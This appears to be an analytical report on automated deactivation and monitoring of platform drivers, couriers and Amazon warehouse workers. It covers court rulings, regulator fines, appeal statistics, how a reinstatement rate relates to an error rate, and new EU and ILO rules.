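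The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a different view of the four drivers' case on April 4, 2023. It ruled that Uber had removed three of them by a solely automated decision, because the company had not shown that its review was "much more than a purely symbolic act." Uber had not explained how the reviewers influenced the outcome or what qualifications they had. There was no sign that anyone had contacted the three drivers before the final decision. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team blocked a driver, then talked to them before deciding whether to make the block permanent.

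The fourth driver lost. Uber said it had interviewed this driver before the deactivation, and nobody disputed this, so the court found it plausible that a person had really made the decision.

The appeal court found that Uber had not proved that its Krakow staff checked flags before approving them, but it did not find that they had approved every flag without looking. Uber described much the same procedure in both courts. The lower court accepted that description in 2021, while the appeal court required evidence in 2023. Any platform that says a person checks every case could face the same demand, and could meet it with records of what reviewers examined and how often they overruled the software.

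Requiring two reviewers to agree helps only if they might reach different conclusions. Suppose one reviewer working alone would confirm 20 percent of false flags. If a second reviewer had the same error rate but made mistakes independently, both would confirm only 4 percent. If the second looked at the same screen, heard nothing from the driver and always agreed with the first, the figure would stay at 20 percent. Calling a driver flagged during a protest might therefore do more good than adding a second reviewer.

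The Dutch court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions, so a platform that adds a real interview to its process may owe the driver less information about the software. The interview does at least give the driver a chance to answer the accusation. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, objects that software can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes, and that the worker needs an explanation in those cases too. The Austrian data protection authority had interpreted the same right more broadly in 2020.

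### Ola's fraud probability scores

Ola's software could reduce drivers' income without deactivating them, by automatically deducting pay for rides it classified as invalid. In March 2021, the district court ordered Ola to disclose the main criteria for these deductions so that drivers could check whether they were correct. Gellert and colleagues believe this was the first time a European court had recognized such a right to an explanation under the GDPR. The court did not extend this right to Ola's system for detecting irregularities or to its profiles of drivers' earnings, because the drivers had not shown that these affected them significantly.

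The appeal court went further and ordered Ola to explain its earnings profiles and its "fraud probability scores". Worker Info Exchange says Ola used both in automated decisions about work and fares. If so, a high fraud score could reduce a driver's income without anyone accusing the driver of fraud. Drivers would notice being deactivated, but they might mistake a drop in trips for a slow week. However, the ruling concerned disclosure, so it doesn't establish how much work any driver lost or whether taking part in a protest would raise the score.

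Uber and Ola argued that explaining their software would reveal trade secrets and help people evade fraud detection. The court said this could not justify withholding everything. The companies could withhold some information to protect their secrets, but they had to disclose the factors behind a decision and explain, in general terms, how much each one counted.

### What Uber had to explain

Six months later, on October 5, 2023, the district court found that Uber had not complied with this order for two of the drivers and owed them 584,000 euros in penalties, or 4,000 euros a day for 146 days. It refused to cap the total. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, Uber had told the drivers more about its human review but nothing meaningful about the automated process. The judge suggested that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to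 protect its business model.

*Uber still dragging its feet on algorithmic transparency, Dutch court finds* (TechCrunch, 2023) describes a third driver, whom an automated rule flagged for possible fee fraud. The rule compared the number of trips the driver completed in a certain period with the number of canceled trips that earned a cancellation fee, and the canceled trips were disproportionately high. The court found that Uber had given the driver enough information about the flag. The driver also wanted to know what ratio Uber considered too high, but the judge agreed with Uber that revealing it would make it "childishly easy" to cheat up to just below the limit.

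This is a good reason to keep the limit secret, but Uber could tell drivers their own ratio and their city's average without revealing the limit. The ratio alone can't establish fraud, because a driver who books trips with himself could have the same ratio as one who waits outside a stadium for passengers who never appear. To tell them apart, a reviewer could check whether the canceled trips all came from a few passenger accounts.

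The rule is also narrower than a simple count of cancellations, which could flag drivers who accept badly paid trips and then cancel them in protest. Those drivers would not normally collect a fee, so this rule should not flag them.

Uber responded that its trained staff had reviewed all three drivers' accounts at the time, and it maintains that the drivers committed fraud, which their side denies. The judges ruled only on how Uber had made its decisions and what it had to disclose. TechCrunch noted that the litigation had not yet considered whether any of the three had committed fraud, so the cases can't be counted as proven false positives.

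### Suspensions without any review

In 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber for automatically deactivating drivers between 2018 and 2022, following a complaint on behalf of 171 French drivers. The French regulator, which cooperated in the investigation, described a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud (CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026)). The Dutch authority found that Uber's software had also suspended drivers for low customer ratings, in some cases permanently.

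*Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Sterling) reports that Uber's systems suspended drivers flagged for taking needless detours to inflate the fare, or for accepting trips they didn't intend to complete. The second reason is the closest link between these cases and worker protest, because drivers who accepted trips and canceled them in protest would have looked the same. No person checked the case before the suspension, so nobody could have distinguished protest from fraud in time. There is no evidence that any of the suspended drivers were protesting.

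Uber says these suspensions were usually brief and that it never permanently deactivated anyone for fraud without human review. It also denies that software made permanent decisions about low ratings. The authority accepts that Uber has stopped the practices it was fined for. Uber has appealed, and the case had no final ruling when the European Data Protection Board published *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* on October 8, 2026.

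Uber contests the fine partly by arguing that few drivers were affected, and says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and excludes everyone suspended for suspected fraud. The authority has not published its own count, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). A planned class action might produce one, because PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers, wants compensation for them and would have to show who lost work.

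### Appeals in Washington State

Washington State offers better evidence of what happens when someone independent of the company helps a driver contest a deactivation. State law gives ride-hailing drivers a right to appeal, and Drivers Union represents them. In *FareShare*, Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues (2025) studied the union's procedure.

When the platform deactivates a driver, it has to notify them and provide the union's contact details. A union representative interviews the driver for up to an hour, often in the driver's own language, and collects messages, earnings records and other evidence. The union's lawyers then ask the company why it deactivated the account and try to negotiate a settlement. If that fails, the case can go to arbitration.

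An earlier study, also conducted in partnership with the union, found that from July 2021 to December 2023, 80 percent of the drivers who qualified for this representation had their deactivations overturned. The union reports that by late 2024, over 1,400 drivers had regained their accounts and drivers had recovered about $3.5 million. The union has an interest in showing that its work succeeds, but whether an account was restored is a fairly simple fact, and the companies could dispute a false count.

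The 80 percent figure is harder to interpret. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues write at one point that platforms overturn 80 percent of deactivations "upon appeal", without mentioning that the figure covers only drivers who qualified for representation. If drivers with weak cases were less likely to qualify, the rate for everyone who wanted to appeal would be lower.

The figure also covers deactivations for reasons other than fraud, such as passenger complaints. Most cases end in a negotiated settlement, and a company might restore an account because it has no evidence or because arbitration would cost more than letting the driver back. Some drivers turned out to deserve their deactivation, and the union counted those cases as successes if the driver learned the reason.

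#### Calculating lost wages

A driver who wins an appeal may also be owed money. The union's calculation takes the driver's earnings $E$ over the 12 weeks, or 84 days, before the deactivation and multiplies the daily average by the number of days without access, $d$:

$$\text{lost wages} = \frac{E}{84} \times d$$

A driver who earned $700 a week averaged $100 a day. After 60 days without access, the claim is $6,000, plus 12 percent interest. If the platform neither supplies earnings records nor accepts the driver's own, the claim can be based on a fixed $200 a day instead, or $12,000 in this example.

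The formula would give less to a driver who had recently been on strike. If the same driver had struck for two of the 12 weeks, the daily average would fall to about $83 and the claim to $5,000. The driver would lose money twice because of the strike, first in fares and then in compensation. Leaving strike days out of both the earnings and the 84 days would prevent the second loss.

FareShare imports a deactivated driver's trip history from their Uber or Lyft account and produces a report for arbitration. Before FareShare, union staff photographed 12 weeks of earnings screens on the driver's phone and typed the figures into a spreadsheet. Sometimes they couldn't, because the deactivation had locked the driver out of the app. In the three months from December 2024, 178 accounts were registered with FareShare. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues found that the tool could cut the time to collect a driver's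 earnings from 25 minutes to two and a half, and the time to prepare a report from two or three hours to two minutes.

The trip data also let the union's lawyers check what the platforms told them. But some data failed to import correctly, and security warnings from the platforms frightened drivers who were already afraid of retaliation. FareShare makes it easier to claim compensation for a company's mistake, but deciding whether the company made one still depends on the evidence for the accusation.

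Even drivers who get their accounts back may recover little money. If $3.5 million were divided equally among 1,400 drivers, each would get $2,500, which is less than two weeks' earnings at $200 a day. The actual payments surely varied, and some drivers may have returned to work without receiving one.

### Surveys and company figures

Other figures on deactivation come from surveys and from the companies. Each of them measures something other than errors.

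| Figure | Whom it covers | Period | Where it comes from | Why it is not an error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of deactivations overturned | Washington drivers who qualified for representation | July 2021 to December 2023 | A study done with Drivers Union | It leaves out everyone else |
| 19% of ride-hailing drivers and 15% of couriers had been deactivated | Workers surveyed for the International Labour Organization | Published in 2021 | A United Nations agency | It includes deserved deactivations |
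| 126 drivers deactivated for low ratings | Uber drivers in Europe | 2021 | Uber | It counts removals and leaves out fraud |
| 5,000 workers removed a month, mostly for fraud | Eternal's couriers in India | January 2026 | Eternal's founder | It assumes the accusations were right |
| 93.7% of flagged passengers confirmed as fraudsters | Passengers flagged by Grab's newest system | One day in late 2025 | Grab | Grab's own reviewers confirmed them, and it gives no figure for drivers |

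Surveys can also miss workers who have lost their accounts for good, because these workers often leave the industry. A survey of current drivers will mostly reach people who were never deactivated or who got their accounts back, so it would undercount deactivations and overstate the share that companies reversed. A survey that recruits people through a campaign against deactivation is likely to include too many workers with a grievance. In either case, researchers usually hear only the worker's side and can't see the company's evidence.

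Companies see the evidence they use to accuse workers of fraud, but they may not learn when an accusation is wrong. Amazon would presumably still count the suspensions of the mother and son on Mechanical Turk as justified if organizers had not intervened.

### Why a reinstatement rate is not an error rate

The success rate of appeals can reveal little about how often accusations are wrong. In an invented example, a platform deactivates 1,000 workers, 200 of them appeal, and 150 win, so 75 percent of appeals succeed. If the platform decides every appeal correctly, it has wrongly deactivated at least 150 of the 1,000 workers.

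Nobody has checked the other 800 cases. If all 800 were fraudsters, the platform made 150 mistakes, or 15 percent of all deactivations. If all 800 were innocent, it made 950 mistakes, or 95 percent. With $D$ deactivations, $A$ appeals and $W$ wins, the limits are

$$\frac{W}{D} \leq \text{wrongful share} \leq \frac{W + (D - A)}{D}$$

Where the true figure lies depends entirely on the people who did not appeal.

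| Share of the 800 who were innocent | Wrongful share of all 1,000 deactivations |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| 10% | 23% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 75% | 75% |
| All | 95% |

The reinstatement rate equals the error rate only if the workers who did not appeal were innocent as often as those who did. The true error rate could be lower than 75 percent, because innocent workers know they did nothing wrong and may be more willing to appeal. It could also be higher, because many innocent workers may not know that they can appeal, may struggle with the language, or may switch to another app, while fraudsters may appeal routinely if they have nothing to lose.

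Mistakes on appeal usually matter less than these missing cases. Suppose 20 of the 150 successful workers had cheated and got their accounts back in a settlement, while ten of the 50 who lost were innocent. Then 140 of the workers who appealed would be innocent instead of 150, and the limits would move only from 15 and 95 percent to 14 and 94 percent.

The share of honest workers who are removed is easy to confuse with the share of removals that are mistaken. If the platform has 100,000 workers, even 950 mistakes would affect fewer than one worker in 100. The company could truthfully say that it almost never removes an honest worker, even if a union correctly objects that nearly everyone removed is honest.

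The same limits apply to Washington's 80 percent. To estimate the share of all deactivations that were wrongful, researchers would need to know how many drivers the companies deactivated in those two and a half years and how many of them appealed. If nearly all had appealed with the union's help, the wrongful share would be close to 80 percent, provided that reinstatement meant the driver was innocent. If only one in 20 had appealed, it could be anywhere from 4 to 99 percent.

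### What data would settle it

The most useful evidence would come from checking a random sample of the workers who did not appeal. In the example, reviewers could pick 200 of the 800 at random, examine the company's evidence and ask each worker for an explanation. If they concluded that 30 percent of the sample were innocent, the estimated share of innocent workers among all 1,000 deactivated would be 39 percent, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. Without the sample, the share could be anywhere from 15 to 95 percent.

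The reviewers would have to be independent of the company, whereas He and Loh's random check at Grab relied on the company's own deactivations. Some workers would be impossible to reach, and the reviewers should report how many, because each unresolved case widens the range again.

Companies would also need to publish the total number of deactivations, including temporary blocks, with the reason for each, how long it lasted, and whether a person reviewed it beforehand. A courier blocked for two days may never appeal, but an innocent one can lose a weekend's income.

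"Innocent" is too vague a category for cases that involve protests. A driver who canceled ten trips as part of a boycott did what the record shows, so a reviewer who asks only whether the cancellations happened will uphold the accusation. Reviewers should record separately whether the act took place, whether the worker deceived anyone for gain, and whether the worker was taking part in a protest. They could then compare deactivations around the date of a strike with those in an ordinary week. They would need to examine every deactivation from around that date, because a local strike might involve only a few hundred couriers and a random sample of the year's cases could easily include none of them.

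## How does warehouse monitoring treat breaks, slowdowns and organizing?

Most warehouse workers are employees, so their company can't remove them just by closing an account. But many of them scan an item every few seconds, which gives the company a much more detailed record of their pauses than a delivery app has of a courier's. Critics claim that this monitoring leads managers to mistake protest for poor work, that it discourages workers from organizing, and that managers use it selectively against union supporters. Each claim needs its own evidence, and most of the available evidence is about Amazon.

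### From scans to warnings

In December 2024, majority staff of the US Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee published an investigation of Amazon's warehouses. They describe several measures for workers with computers at their stations. The rate is the number of tasks a worker completes per hour, and takt time is the number of seconds between scans. "Unknown idle time" builds up when a worker is logged on but inactive, or is logged off for at least 30 minutes in total without a "valid reason". If it exceeds an hour in one shift, Amazon records it as "time off task". Under an earlier rule that Amazon described to members of Congress in 2020, time off task began after five unplanned minutes between scans.

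Managers can see these figures during the shift. One worker described a bar on the manager's screen that is gray while someone works at a normal rate and turns blue when they are off task. The manager can ask for an explanation, decide how much of that time to excuse, and issue a written warning. A final warning and dismissal may follow.

Amazon gave the committee a spreadsheet of such warnings. One went to a worker who was idle for 48 minutes between 7:30 and 12:10 on December 22, 2023, and said they had needed the restroom several times. The manager excused 14 minutes, which the warning describes as the walk there and back. The manager also noted that the restroom had been open, and issued the warning for the other 34 minutes. The manager knew the worker's reason and rejected most of it, so confusion in the data can't explain this warning. The 34 minutes were also well short of the hour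 that counts as time off task, so workers can be disciplined before they reach that threshold.

In two cases in the spreadsheet, more than ten days passed before the manager told the worker about the consequences. Few people could say after ten days why they had stopped scanning for 12 minutes. One worker told the committee's staff that she carried a notebook to record her time, and another used a watch timer.

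Under a separate procedure for slow work, Amazon compares workers with others who do the same job in the same building, and may discipline the slowest 5 percent. The company says it rarely dismisses anyone this way and that it has no "fixed quotas". The committee's staff call this denial a word game, because workers showed them a whiteboard with expected rates of up to 600 packages an hour. The staff relied on workers who agreed to talk to them, so the report can't show how common each practice is, though the definitions and the restroom warning come from Amazon.

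### Four reasons for the same gap

Suppose Amazon expects a worker shelving items to scan one every 12 seconds, or 300 an hour. The worker scans one item at 10:00 and the next at 10:12.

| What happened | What the scanner shows | What else could reveal the reason |
|---|---|---|
| The worker went to the toilet | No scans for 12 minutes | The worker's explanation |
| A fallen pallet blocked the aisle | No scans for 12 minutes | A repair request, or gaps for everyone in that aisle |
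| The worker saw a damaged shelf and waited for a safety check | No scans for 12 minutes | A safety report |
| The worker joined a deliberate slowdown by stopping for 12 minutes | No scans for 12 minutes | A demand to management, or gaps for others who joined |

In all four cases the worker misses 60 scans over 12 minutes, and the rate for that hour falls from 300 scans to 240. Three such gaps add up to 36 minutes. One worker told the committee's staff that her warehouse issued a warning for gaps totaling more than 30 minutes in a ten-hour shift.

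Simultaneous gaps, like couriers' log-offs, would suggest a common cause but not identify it. A supervisor could walk over and find out whether it was a blocked aisle or a protest.

A slowdown doesn't have to involve a gap. If the worker scans an item every 15 seconds instead of every 12, the rate also falls to 240 an hour, but no pause is long enough to look like idle time. The slowdown shows up only in the rate, and because Amazon compares workers with each other, the consequences depend on how many take part. Among 200 workers, the slowest 5 percent are ten people. If 20 workers slow down and the rest keep to 300 an hour, all ten will be participants. If all 200 slow down by the same proportion, the ranking doesn't change, and the bottom ten are the same people as before. In 2020, Amazon also required a worker's rate to be at or below half the expected rate before the worker faced consequences.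 That condition would have protected everyone in this example, but the committee's staff did not know whether it still applied.

Asking workers for their reasons is a good safeguard for someone whose aisle was blocked. It works much less well for protesters, who must either lie or reveal that they are protesting. US labor law generally protects a full strike but not a slowdown on the job, so an honest answer could get them fired.

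The committee's examples involve toilet breaks, injuries and broken conveyor belts, but no protests. They show that managers can penalize a pause that had a good reason, which makes it plausible that they would also penalize a protest without recognizing it. In a slowdown, though, the company's record is accurate because the participants are working more slowly. A manager is mistaken only if they attribute the lower rate to laziness or lack of skill.

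### The French ruling on measuring pauses

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, objected to measuring short pauses at all. On December 27, 2023, it fined Amazon France Logistique, which runs Amazon's large French warehouses, 32 million euros. According to the CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024), the regulator accepted that Amazon needed scanners but considered three of Amazon's indicators illegal. It also objected to Amazon keeping all the data and indicators for every worker for 31 days.

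The indicators covered both fast and slow work. The "Stow Machine Gun" flagged an error when someone scanned two items less than 1.25 seconds apart, since very quick scanning makes mistakes more likely. "Idle time" flagged scanner inactivity of ten minutes or more, and "latency under ten minutes" flagged interruptions of one to ten minutes. The regulator reasoned that workers might have to justify any pause, however short. It added that supervisors already had plenty of real-time data and that weekly totals would be enough to evaluate and train staff. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, Amazon said it monitored 43 quality indicators through the scanners.

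Amazon said it measured idle time to find and fix problems in the supply chain, not to control workers' every movement, SecurityWeek reports. That use is reasonable, since an idle scanner may well indicate a blocked aisle. The company nevertheless promised to switch off the speed warning and to report idle time only after 30 minutes. It also appealed, calling the regulator's conclusions "factually incorrect", according to Reuters' *Amazon appeals $34.6 million fine by French regulator over staff monitoring*.

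On December 23, 2025, the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, partly granted the appeal. It ruled that the indicators were lawful but that keeping all of them for 31 days was not, and it cut the fine to 15 million euros, according to ACA-Europe's *Flash 1/26* (2026), a bulletin on European court decisions.

| Practice | Regulator, 2023 | Council of State, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
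| Flagging scans less than 1.25 seconds apart | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Flagging ten minutes or more without a scan | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Flagging shorter interruptions | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Keeping all the indicators for 31 days | Unlawful | Unlawful |

PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* reports that the court found the idle-time indicator proportionate because it ignored pauses of less than ten consecutive minutes. The court accepted the latency indicator because it covered only the moments just before and after scheduled breaks. The court described this indicator more narrowly than the regulator did, which explains part of their disagreement. It also found "serious negligence" in Amazon's data retention, because the company could not show why it needed to keep every indicator for a month.

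The case was about privacy, and neither decision discusses strikes. The ruling lets Amazon flag the 12-minute gap in the example, whatever caused it. The limit on retention could matter more to organizers. A manager who learns that someone supports a union could search a month of detailed records for pauses to penalize, and would find less if the company kept only weekly totals. But workers may need the same records to prove that colleagues with similar gaps received no warning, so early deletion protects them best if they can get a copy first.

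### The union campaign at Bessemer

The best-known evidence on monitoring and organizing comes from Amazon's warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, where workers voted in 2021 on whether to join the Retail, Wholesale and Department Store Union. Teke Wiggin, a researcher at Northwestern University, published a study of the company's campaign, *Weaponizing the Workplace*, in February 2025. Wiggin interviewed dozens of workers and used freedom of information requests to get documents from the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces US law on organizing. Boguslaw (2025) described the findings in The American Prospect.

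Amazon used the devices that direct warehouse work to send anti-union messages and to ask questions that workers believed were meant to find out whether they supported the union. At compulsory meetings, staff scanned workers to check their efficiency and disciplinary records while managers argued against the union. Amazon also sent messages through the app that workers needed for shift changes, overtime and pay records, so they could hardly ignore it.

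At the same time, Amazon made the monitoring less harsh, which Wiggin calls "algorithmic slack-cutting". It enforced quotas less strictly and stopped automatically dismissing workers who missed them. It also sent human resources managers to the warehouse floor, because workers had complained that the department was almost fully automated. The company could tighten the rules again after the vote.

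The leniency during the union campaign is strong evidence that managers controlled how strictly the software enforced quotas. If they could suspend automatic dismissals then, they could also have suspended them for workers with a good reason for a slow week. The leniency does not show that managers singled out union supporters, since everyone in the building benefited.

Other findings come closer to singling people out. Amazon monitored more than 43 Facebook groups, most of them nominally private, and collected posts for possible investigation, including posts about planned strikes or protests. Some employees told Wiggin that Amazon had fired them for their posts about working conditions. If they were right, the company was punishing speech it had read and understood. Reiber, Kim and colleagues (2026) distinguish this kind of surveillance from "screaming", their term for sending anti-union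 propaganda through digital networks, and from "spacing", which makes it harder for workers to talk to each other. The messages on the scanners are an example of screaming, and sending them doesn't require the company to misinterpret anything.

Workers rejected the union by 1,798 votes to 738. Boguslaw writes that this proves the system of surveillance and discipline is highly effective, but the result can't show that, because only 43 percent of the 5,867 eligible workers cast a counted vote and the study has no comparable warehouse with less monitoring. New Labor Forum's *It'll Take a Movement* (2021) called the defeat unsurprising and described it as more remarkable that the union campaign had reached a vote. Cutting workers slack may also have won some of them over by making the job more bearable. Labor board officials called for a second election over claims that Amazon had illegally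 influenced the first, which suggests that Amazon's campaign was improper but doesn't show how much the monitoring contributed to the result.

Monitoring might also discourage organizing even when no union campaign is under way. Fairwork, a research project that assesses working conditions, found that the technology in Amazon's UK warehouses had left workers feeling more isolated, though it noted that problems with worker representation predated the technology. People who have to account for a ten-minute absence have little time to talk to colleagues about a union. Measuring the effect would require comparing, for example, union support before and after a warehouse relaxed its limits on idle time.

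A union would need to compare workers with similar records to show that managers enforce idle-time rules selectively. In a hypothetical example, 40 workers exceed 30 idle minutes in a week, and ten of them openly support the union. If managers warn eight of the ten supporters but only six of the other 30 workers, exceeding 30 minutes can't account for the difference. Amazon has the idle-time and warning data for such a comparison, but neither Boguslaw's account nor the committee's report includes one.

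When Amazon paused discipline for speed and quality at the start of the pandemic in March 2020, an internal team noticed that managers wrote up more workers for behavior, attendance and safety. Managers may have been looking for other grounds to punish the same people. But the pandemic also brought new safety rules and more absences, which could have caused the increase.

### Routing orders around a strike

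Nantina Vgontzas (2022) studied how Amazon's algorithms control warehouse workers. According to Irani's summary of the research, the algorithms route packing and shipping around places where workers are striking or slowing down, which makes collective action less effective. Software can do this without recording anything about the strikers.

Suppose a warehouse normally ships 100,000 orders a day and a strike cuts this to 40,000. If three other warehouses can each ship 15,000 more, they can cover 45,000 of the 60,000 missing orders, and only 15,000 will be late. In the busiest week of the year, the other warehouses might each have room for only 5,000 more, and 45,000 orders would be late.

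This may be one reason to strike at the busiest time of the year. Holt (2026) reported in *Amazon workers around the world plan strikes and protests on Black Friday* that workers in more than 20 countries would join a campaign for union recognition over Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Strikes in several countries at once could also leave Amazon with fewer places to send orders.

Rerouting, like the delivery platforms' circuit breaker, can work without identifying a strike. Amazon has an ordinary business reason to ship from wherever it can, and customers benefit. But rerouting still affects workers, and correcting the false flags in their records would not change that effect.

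### Coupang's reported blacklist

In February 2024, the broadcaster MBC reported that a logistics subsidiary of Coupang, South Korea's largest online retailer, had kept a list of more than 16,000 people it did not want to hire again, along with its reasons. The list was reportedly compiled by people rather than software and included journalists. Coupang defended its assessments of staff as a legitimate way to keep its workplaces safe.

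A company may have good reason not to rehire someone who stole from it or attacked a colleague. That doesn't justify excluding a journalist who took a warehouse job to report on conditions, or a worker who complained about them. If the report is accurate, whoever added such people to the list knew whom they were excluding. The label could also last much longer than a low rate, because a person who can't get another shift can't build a better record.

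### The US labor board's changing position

The general counsel of the US labor board, its chief prosecutor, briefly took a strong position against intrusive monitoring. In a memo of October 31, 2022, the general counsel warned that tracking workers' movements, recording their conversations and monitoring their computers could deter them from acting together, according to the National Law Review. The general counsel also raised the concern that employers could use the data to discipline people unfairly. Venable's *Acting NLRB GC Cowen Rescinds Multiple Abruzzo-Era Memos* (2025) describes the memo's central idea as a rebuttable presumption, meaning the employer would be treated as having broken the law unless it could show otherwise.

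Under this approach, a worker at a warehouse like Bessemer would not have had to prove what a manager was thinking, because the company would have had to justify its monitoring. But the general counsel only decides which cases to bring and how to argue them, so the memo did not bind the board's members or the courts.

William Cowen, the acting general counsel under President Trump, withdrew the memo on February 14, 2025, together with many others. He cited an unsustainable backlog of cases, writing in the NLRB's *GC 25-05 Rescission of Certain General Counsel Memoranda* that "if we attempt to accomplish everything, we risk accomplishing nothing." The withdrawal ended a prosecution policy but did not change the law. An employer that monitors workers to punish organizing can still break that law, but workers have lost the presumption that the memo proposed.

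The National Labor Relations Board became less favorable to unions in 2026. In August, the Senate confirmed two members, including the board's third Republican, as Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift* reports. In September, the new majority overturned a precedent that had given workers some leeway for outbursts on picket lines and in other protected protests, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. Employers can therefore more easily treat angry words during a protest as ordinary misconduct.

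In October, the NLRB upheld a Tesla rule that restricted the use of the company's technology at a New York factory where employees were organizing (Law360's *NLRB Backs Tesla In Workplace Tech Rule Row*). The case concerned workers' use of an employer's technology, not the employer's monitoring of workers. The ruling still matters for organizing because Amazon used its devices at Bessemer to send its own arguments to every worker.

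Amazon has also lost cases. In June 2026, a labor board judge found that it had broken federal law by refusing to recognize the Teamsters union at a San Francisco delivery center, and ordered it to bargain (Dent, 2026, *Amazon ordered to bargain with Teamsters*). In October, the board asked a federal appeals court to uphold a similar order for a Staten Island warehouse where workers had voted for a union in 2022 (Law360, *NLRB Says Amazon's Union Vote Challenges Fall Short*). These disputes are about recognition and bargaining, so they don't settle how far an employer may track its workers' pauses.

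Campaigners want the board to go further than the 2022 memo. EPIC's *Who's Got the Power?* (2026), published with the National Institute for Workers' Rights, asks the board to presume that the more intrusive forms of electronic surveillance are illegal and to treat algorithmic management as an unfair labor practice in itself. The second demand seems too broad, because it could cover software that only tells a worker which shelf to go to next. The board's current majority is unlikely to grant either demand. EPIC also wants employers to disclose all workplace surveillance. If that included idle-time records and the warnings based on them, a union could check whether managers had warned its supporters for pauses they excused in others.

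## What does the law now require?

The newest laws on algorithmic management regulate deactivation, including the reason the worker gets, who makes the decision, which data the company may use and what it owes for a mistake. They do not mention protests that a company mistakes for fraud. The most detailed of these laws is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive. Its rules on algorithmic management protect self-employed workers as well as employees. They apply only to platforms, so they do not cover an ordinary warehouse, even one where software tracks workers closely.

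### Most countries missed the deadline

A directive sets goals that each member state must write into its own law. The deadline for this one was December 2, 2026, and only four of the 27 states met it (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). The four were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive.

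The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) counted only three countries, not including Lithuania, and reported that France was still drafting its law. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) describes how Germany's Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, had recently asked the government, which had not yet presented a bill, to do so. The chamber also suggested making food delivery platforms employ their couriers directly instead of through subcontractors.

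The delay matters because workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has put it into national law. A courier in Milan can now use Italy's version, while one in Paris still depends on older rules. Stawiska reports that unions fear some governments will weaken existing labor laws when they implement the directive, although it forbids using it to justify lowering workers' protection.

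### A reason the worker can check

Under the European Union directive, platforms have to tell workers which main factors their automated systems use, how much each factor counts, and why they suspend accounts. Workers must get this information by their first working day, and again before any change that affects working conditions. A platform that wanted to double the penalty for absence in the week before a strike would have to tell workers first.

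A platform that uses software to help restrict or suspend an account must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. It must also name a contact person the worker can discuss the facts with. An early reason can be valuable evidence, as Foodpanda's first notice to its riders in Davao was.

The directive doesn't specify how detailed this first statement must be. In the Amsterdam cases, Uber told most of the accused drivers little more than that it had found fraudulent activity, and courts will have to decide whether such a message is enough. The standard is clearer if the worker asks for a review, when the platform must send a "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated" written reply within two weeks.

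A weaker version of this right may eventually apply outside Europe. On June 12, 2026, the annual conference of the International Labour Organization, the UN's labor agency, adopted the first binding international standard devoted to platform work. The *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), known as Convention 193, entitles workers to a written explanation of significant decisions that harm their access to work, but only if they ask. This right covers only decisions that an automated system "generated", whereas the EU directive also covers decisions that software merely supported. A company could therefore argue that the convention doesn't cover a suspension if a person approved the software's flag.

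De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, argues that an explanation of a decision should indicate whether fraud indicators, cancellations or acceptance rates influenced it. That would help a courier penalized after a boycott, but this is one scholar's reading, and De Stefano assisted the workers' side in the negotiations. The conference adopted the convention by 406 votes to 8. The United States voted against it, according to Littler's *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers*. The convention binds only countries that ratify it and takes effect a year after the second ratification, so it can't be in force anywhere before June 2027.

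Seattle has had its own law since January 1, 2025. It covers app-based workers such as food couriers and pet sitters. Companies must give them notice, records and human review of all deactivations (Seattle City Council, 2023). Ride-hailing drivers already had similar rights under Washington State law. Companies must also send the city certain records every quarter, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*. If these records show how many workers each company removed and why, they could give researchers some of the totals needed to estimate how often accusations are wrong.

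Uber and Instacart, a grocery delivery company, tried to block the ordinance in court. A lower court refused to block it, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in March 2026, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge* (2026).

### A person who decides

Article 22 of the GDPR bans serious decisions made by software alone, with three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or on consent has to let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The software can still act before a human looks at the case, and a courier may lose a weekend's pay in the meantime.

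The European Union directive is stricter about platforms. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. The rule makes no exception for short suspensions, so it would prohibit the automatic blocks of a couple of hours that one delivery manager described to Dasgupta and colleagues, and the temporary fraud suspensions for which the Dutch authority fined Uber.

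It is less clear whether the rule covers scores. When a strike lowered a Deliveroo rider's score in Italy, the rider could still log in but had to book shifts after most were gone. A court might consider this equivalent to a restriction if the rider lost most of their hours, but perhaps not if they lost one shift.

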